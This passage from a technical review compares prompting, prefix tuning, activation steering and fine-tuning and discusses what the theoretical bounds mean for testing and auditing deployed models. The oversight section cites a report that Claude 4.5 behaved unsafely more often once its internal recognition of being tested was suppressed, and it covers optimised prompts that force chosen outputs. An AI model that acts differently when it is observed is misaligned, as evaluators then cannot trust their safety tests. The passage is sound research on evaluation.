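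A model may still be able to do a task that pretraining never covered if the task breaks down into familiar steps. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, treat a language model as choosing among the tasks in its pretraining data. A task with zero probability can never be chosen, but a plan can carry it out as a series of tasks that can be chosen. Errors accumulate across the steps, so one unfamiliar or unstable step can spoil the result. Tong, Zeng and Zhang take the plan as given and do not examine how a model would find it.

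### Prompting and fine-tuning on unfamiliar tasks

Comparisons on ordinary language tasks are hard to interpret because the pretraining data may contain the answers. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by generating artificial languages from formal grammars. It tested whether 18 open models, with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters, gave a grammatical string a higher probability than a string with one error. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

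Fine-tuning brought every model above 0.99 with enough training strings, such as 512. With up to 32 strings in the prompt, the average for each model family was between 0.59 and 0.78. Among models of about 7 billion parameters, fine-tuning usually did better than prompting even with the same number of examples, and its lead grew as the number increased. Prompting came close to fine-tuning in Qwen-2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B.

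The choice of symbols made a large difference to prompting. When Ghosh and colleagues wrote the same grammar with tokens that the model had barely seen in pretraining, prompting gave its worst results, while fine-tuning changed much less. A general interpreter that reads a grammar from its prompt should depend less on the symbols. This result fits the finding that readers in language models can only match features that the model already represents.

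Although prompting was worse in some respects, it did about as well as the other method when the researchers tested the models on altered versions of the grammar. Both methods succeeded only on the version closest to the original. The study used only example strings as prompts, so it does not show what a trained soft prompt or prefix could do.

In *ReasonCACHE*, Gupta, Isola and colleagues (2026) obtained much better results with trained prefixes at every layer. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on worked reasoning problems and tested it on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The prefix reached 41.92 percent, ahead of both LoRA and full fine-tuning, while example prompts and soft prompts at the input layer brought only modest gains. On problems from the AIME mathematics competition, the prefix left accuracy unchanged at about 13 percent, while updating the weights lowered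 it to about 10 percent.

Gupta and colleagues also prove that a prefix is strictly more expressive than LoRA in some cases. A low-rank update can only change the values computed from the input tokens, within limits set by its own rank and that of the tokens, whereas a prefix adds values that can point in any direction. This result is compatible with the limit on relative attention, which applies to a prefix but not to LoRA, because each method can make changes that the other can't.

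These benchmarks show that ordinary prefixes can compete with weight updates when training data is plentiful, whereas the PrefixMemory-Tuning experiments used one example per class. They do not show that a prefix can install a new skill, because the model had probably learned the tested reasoning during pretraining. A more direct test would train such prefixes on artificial languages like those of Ghosh and colleagues, where the model cannot have learned the answer in pretraining.

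## What the bounds would mean for steering a deployed model

A company that serves one language model to many customers may want it to behave differently for each without retraining it. Usually someone writes a prompt, tries it on examples and fixes whatever goes wrong. An explicit error bound would offer more certainty than testing on examples.

If a prompt passes 10,000 randomly drawn test cases without a failure, we can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 0.03 percent on inputs drawn the same way. The test gives no assurance about inputs that someone picks to cause a failure. A bound like the one Hu and colleagues prove for their two-layer module covers every allowed input, including those.

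An operator could also use a bound to work out in advance how large a prompt to prepare for a chosen error. In *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering*, for instance, the ranks of the target's weight matrices limit the number of prompt tokens. Since the weights never change, one copy of the model could serve every task.

However, the bounds guarantee only that the emulation will be close to a target, and someone has to supply the target's weights. An operator who wants more polite answers has a description or some examples rather than three weight matrices. Even a perfect emulation will give rude answers on any input where the target does.

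### From one head to a whole model

A bound on a head applies to a deployed model only if the model's weights belong to the class that the theorem covers. Hu and colleagues suggest that their findings help explain how GPT-style models switch algorithms, but note that their formal proofs concern attention-only modules. *Theoretical Foundations of Prompt Engineering* is more explicit about the gap between its theory and deployed models. Its theorem does not imply that a language model with a finite context can perform arbitrary tasks, and its construction omits layer normalisation.

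The interface must also accept the kind of prompt that the proof uses. Most of the constructions need vectors, but most users can only send text. Activation steering, which adds a vector to a model's internal activations as it runs, shows a similar gap. Only finitely many text prompts fit into a context window, so text can produce only finitely many of the internal states in a continuous space. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove that a steered state almost surely matches none of them.

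The theorem is about exact matches. It would hold even for a steering vector a billionth as long, which would hardly ever change the output, so it doesn't rule out a text prompt with practically the same effect. In experiments on three open models, the researchers tried to recover prompts from steered activations and to match the activations with prompts full of examples. Neither approach came close, but two different internal states can lead to the same text.

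Someone also has to find the prompt, and *Theoretical Foundations of Prompt Engineering* gives no algorithm for that. Training a soft prompt can make a model perform worse. In *Soft Head Selection for Injecting ICL-Derived Task Embeddings*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained a soft prompt of 81,920 numbers, equivalent to 20 token vectors, for Llama-3.1-8B. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, the model answered 10.6 percent correctly with the soft prompt and 18.0 percent without it. The search probably failed, since a prompt that the model ignored would have done better.

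The last condition is that the error stays small through the rest of the network. Suppose an emulated head in the first of 32 layers causes an error of $\varepsilon$ in that layer's output, and each of the 31 later layers can multiply an error by up to $\Lambda$. The final error is then at most $\Lambda^{31}\varepsilon$. If every layer adds a new error of $\varepsilon$, the errors accumulate as they would in a chain of 32 subprograms:

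| Factor per layer | Error from layer 1 only | New error in every layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $0.04\,\varepsilon$ | $9.7\,\varepsilon$ |
| 1 | $\varepsilon$ | $32\,\varepsilon$ |
| 1.1 | $19\,\varepsilon$ | $201\,\varepsilon$ |
| 1.5 | $288{,}000\,\varepsilon$ | $863{,}000\,\varepsilon$ |
| 2 | 2.1 billion $\varepsilon$ | 4.3 billion $\varepsilon$ |

A residual connection passes an error on at full size, and the layer's own response to the error is added to it. The guaranteed limit on how much each layer multiplies the error is therefore usually above 1. Even if that limit is 1.1, guaranteeing a final error of 0.01 requires an error of about 0.0005 in the first layer. In Hu and colleagues' module, where the number of heads is inversely proportional to the error per coordinate, this would take roughly 19 times as many heads as an error of 0.01.

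Real networks may behave better than the worst case. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, compared how a steering vector and a prompt for the same behaviour change the activations of Llama-3.2-3B. The mismatch between the two changes was larger than the prompt's effect in the layer where they added the vector, but smaller than the prompt's effect in later layers. Later layers seem to correct part of the mismatch. However, the mismatch is measured relative to the prompt's effect, so the ratio could have fallen because that effect grew, even if the mismatch itself did not shrink.

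Errors can also build up as the model generates text. If each of the final scores for the next token is off by at most 0.01, no token's probability changes by more than about 2 percent. Over 500 tokens, these changes can compound, so the probability of the whole answer can change by a factor of up to $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

### Prompting, steering and weight updates compared

None of the theorems discussed so far meets all of these conditions for a deployed model, so the choice between methods depends on measurements. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can follow an ordinary instruction while bringing in a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 on its use of the concept, its relevance to the instruction and its fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any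 rating is zero.

The table shows scores for the concepts drawn from layer 20 of two instruction-tuned models. The first seven rows come from Wu and colleagues, and the last two from Heyman and Vandeputte's comparison with later methods.

| Method | What it changes | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Text before the instruction | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| LoReFT | Activations, by a trained low-rank edit | 0.722 | 0.777 |
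| Full fine-tuning | All weights | 0.714 | not tested |
| LoRA | Weights, by a low-rank update | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| ReFT-r1 | Activations, along one trained direction | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Difference in means | Activations, along one measured direction | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations, along one learned feature | 0.151 | 0.191 |
| HyperSteer | Activations, by an edit that a second network predicts | 0.742 | 1.091 |
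| Imitation of prompting | Activations, in every layer | 0.871 | 1.120 |

In the original comparison, prompting performed best on both models and improved most with model size. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, note that the comparison can seem unfair because the models had been trained to follow instructions. Prompting's lead therefore comes partly from that training rather than from attention alone.

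Jørgensen and Hansen also dispute the low score for sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many features without labelled data. The features need labels to be used for steering, and they suspected that the existing labels were poor. They relabelled features of Gemma-2-9B by matching them to the tags on Stack Exchange posts. Steering with the best matches came close to LoRA's score but stayed below prompting's. However, this test used new concepts, and prompting also scored higher on them than on the original ones.

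Heyman and Vandeputte began by observing that a steering prompt strongly changes the activations of some response tokens and barely changes those of others. The prefix formula allows for this, because the prefix's share of attention differs from token to token. Their method adds one direction per layer, scaled by a coefficient that it computes from each token's activations. They trained it to reproduce the activations that successful prompts cause.

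The result beat prompting on both models, although the smaller model's answers became noticeably less relevant to the instruction. A version with the same coefficient for every token still scored 0.783 and 1.053, so most of the score does not depend on varying the coefficient between tokens.

On twelve types of formatting instruction, prompting was more accurate than the best steering method with Gemma-2-9B (85.7 percent against 71.9) but less accurate with Mistral-7B (61.8 percent against 69.2). Five of the types include a detail, such as the number of sections, that a text prompt can state but a steering vector trained for the whole type cannot specify. Adding steering to a prompt raised accuracy above prompting alone on all four models, but sometimes made the text less coherent.

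*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) criticises the choice of concepts in AxBench. The concepts come from sparse autoencoder features, which are often very narrow, and the benchmark samples its instructions at random instead of designing them to test each concept. A high score shows that a method can work a topic into an answer, but not that it can make a model run a new algorithm.

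Park and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks with an intervention of the same form as the prefix formula. At the last token of the input, they replace each head's output $o$ with

$$(1-\alpha)\,o+\alpha\,t,$$

where $t$ is that head's average output on prompts with ten examples. Training sets only $\alpha$, one number for each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B. The accuracies in percent were:

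| Method | Trained numbers | 57 short tasks | ANLI | MMLU-Pro | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0 | 9.9 | 0.0 | 18.0 | 16.4 |
| Ten examples in the prompt | 0 | 76.8 | 44.0 | 36.5 | 47.2 |
| Soft prompt | 81,920 | 75.1 | 33.2 | 10.6 | 33.5 |
| Mixing in $t$ | 1,024 | 90.0 | 47.3 | 38.8 | 58.0 |
| LoRA | 3.4 million | 86.8 | 45.8 | 41.0 | 60.4 |

Averaged over the four benchmarks, mixing in $t$ did as well as LoRA, so a bias on each head can evidently achieve a great deal. But the vectors $t$ come from the model's own response to examples, so the method draws on skills the model already has. Some of the gain may also come from learning the expected form of an answer. The task in ANLI is to judge whether one statement follows from another, with three possible answers, so the model's score of zero without examples suggests that it was not answering in the right form.

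### Which outputs a prompt can reach

Control theory studies which states an operator can bring a system into by choosing its inputs. *Taming AI Bots* (2023) applied it to language models, and called a model controllable if, for every meaningful sentence, some starting input leads the model to produce that sentence with near certainty. Later that year, *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) proved a limit on the outputs that a prompt of $k$ tokens can produce in one attention head.

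The prefix formula gives the same limit. Let $t_\perp$ be the part of the head's original output that lies at right angles to the desired output. The prompt's contribution $b$ has to cancel it, so $(1-\alpha)\|t_\perp\|=\alpha\|b_\perp\|$. Since $\alpha/(1-\alpha)=P/C$, this requires

$$\|t_\perp\|\le\frac{k\,E\,R}{C},$$

where $E$ is the largest exponentiated score that an allowed prompt token can have and $R$ is the greatest length of its value vector. With $E=4$, $R=1$ and $C=20$, each token can cancel at most 0.2. If $\|t_\perp\|=0.9$, no prompt of four tokens can reach the desired output. Five tokens get past this limit, but that does not guarantee that they can reach it.

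Bhargava and colleagues searched for short prompts that would make a model continue a Wikipedia text with a chosen token. With up to ten prompt tokens, they could make the true next token the most likely one in at least 97 percent of cases on each of the three models they tested, the largest with 40 billion parameters. For tokens among the model's 75 most likely continuations, the figure was at least 85 percent. For tokens drawn from the whole range of likelihood, it was 46 percent on Falcon-7B. Some of the least likely tokens became the most likely after four prompt tokens or fewer, so a low probability under ordinary prompts does not rule out an output.

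These percentages are lower bounds, because a prompt may exist even when the search fails to find one. They also measure something weaker than emulation, because the researchers searched for a new prompt for each text. A prompt that only biases the model could produce many of these results.

Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, come closer to ordinary use. They estimate which outputs users can reach from nearly all starting points with a given style of request. Their method samples requests and records the outcomes, and it needs no knowledge of the model's internals. To find every outcome that has a probability of at least $p$, among $N$ possible outcomes and with confidence $1-\delta$, it needs

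$$m\ge\max\left(N,\ \frac{\ln(\delta/N)}{\ln(1-p)}\right)$$

samples. For ten outcomes, 95 percent confidence and $p=0.05$, that is 104 samples.

Models had trouble writing stories at a requested level of formality. Without examples, none of three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters could cover the full range within five rounds of feedback. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could, but SmolLM3-3B still could not. Larger Qwen models did better, but even the 14-billion-parameter version missed the requested level by an average of about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, where random answers would miss by 0.33.

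Bhargava and colleagues optimised their prompts token by token, while Cheng and colleagues used plain requests, which may explain part of the contrast between their results. Some prompt may be able to elicit outputs that a normal user would rarely manage to get.

### Consequences for testing and oversight

If prompts can program a model, freezing and testing its weights does not limit what it can compute. Certifying the weights would be like certifying a processor without the software that people later run on it. Developers would have to keep a record of their system prompts, repeat tests when these change, and decide who may supply vectors as well as text. Capping prompt length would do little to restrict what the model computes, since even 100 tokens allow about $2^{1{,}500}$ different prompts.

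If prompts only select among existing skills, what the model learned in training limits what a prompt can make it do. Tests of the weights are then more informative, but nobody has a complete list of a model's skills. A plan can also combine familiar skills into an unfamiliar task, as Tong, Zeng and Zhang argue.

The two readings differ most in what a failed search means. Suppose testers try many prompts and also fine-tune the model, and it still cannot do some dangerous task. This is good evidence that the skill is missing if prompts can only select skills the model already has, but weaker evidence if prompts can program the model, because a longer prompt that nobody tried might supply the procedure.

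On either reading, finding rare behaviour by sampling takes many samples. In Cheng and colleagues' formula, looking for outcomes with a probability of one in a million takes about 5.3 million samples instead of 104. Their guarantees also hold only for the distribution of requests that the tester chose, so they don't cover a user who writes differently or deliberately looks for a failure.

Mishra and colleagues argue that evaluators should separate tests that use internal access from tests that use only prompts. Producing a behaviour by steering a model's activations does not show that a customer could produce it through a chat window. But internal access can reveal problems that prompts miss. They cite a report from Anthropic in which Claude 4.5 gave almost no unsafe responses in standard tests. When researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test, unsafe behaviour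 became more common, reaching 8 percent in one trial. If a developer publishes the weights, any user can intervene on the model's internals, so prompt-only tests no longer cover everything users can do.

Hu and colleagues describe their prompt design as an "interpretable, verifiable recipe", and for their own module it gives auditors a partial test for behaviour hidden in a prompt. An auditor who knows the layout can read the target head's weights from the appended coordinates, check that every token carries the same description, and rebuild the head.

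An auditor with a list of forbidden heads would have to compare products such as $W_Q^\top W_K$, because heads with different weights can compute the same function. The theorem also covers only inputs in the correct format. If different tokens carry different descriptions, the module still runs, but the bound no longer limits what it computes. An auditor could reject such inputs, but would still have to work out what the permitted heads do on every content.

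A deployed language model has no labelled coordinates to read. If a text prompt does contain a program, nobody knows in general how the model encodes it. The theorem doesn't help, because it starts with a known program and shows what behaviour results. The difficulty is more fundamental for the Turing-complete transformers of Qiu and colleagues, because by Rice's theorem no procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given nontrivial property. A limit on running time removes this obstacle in principle, but the auditor may still have too many possible inputs to check.
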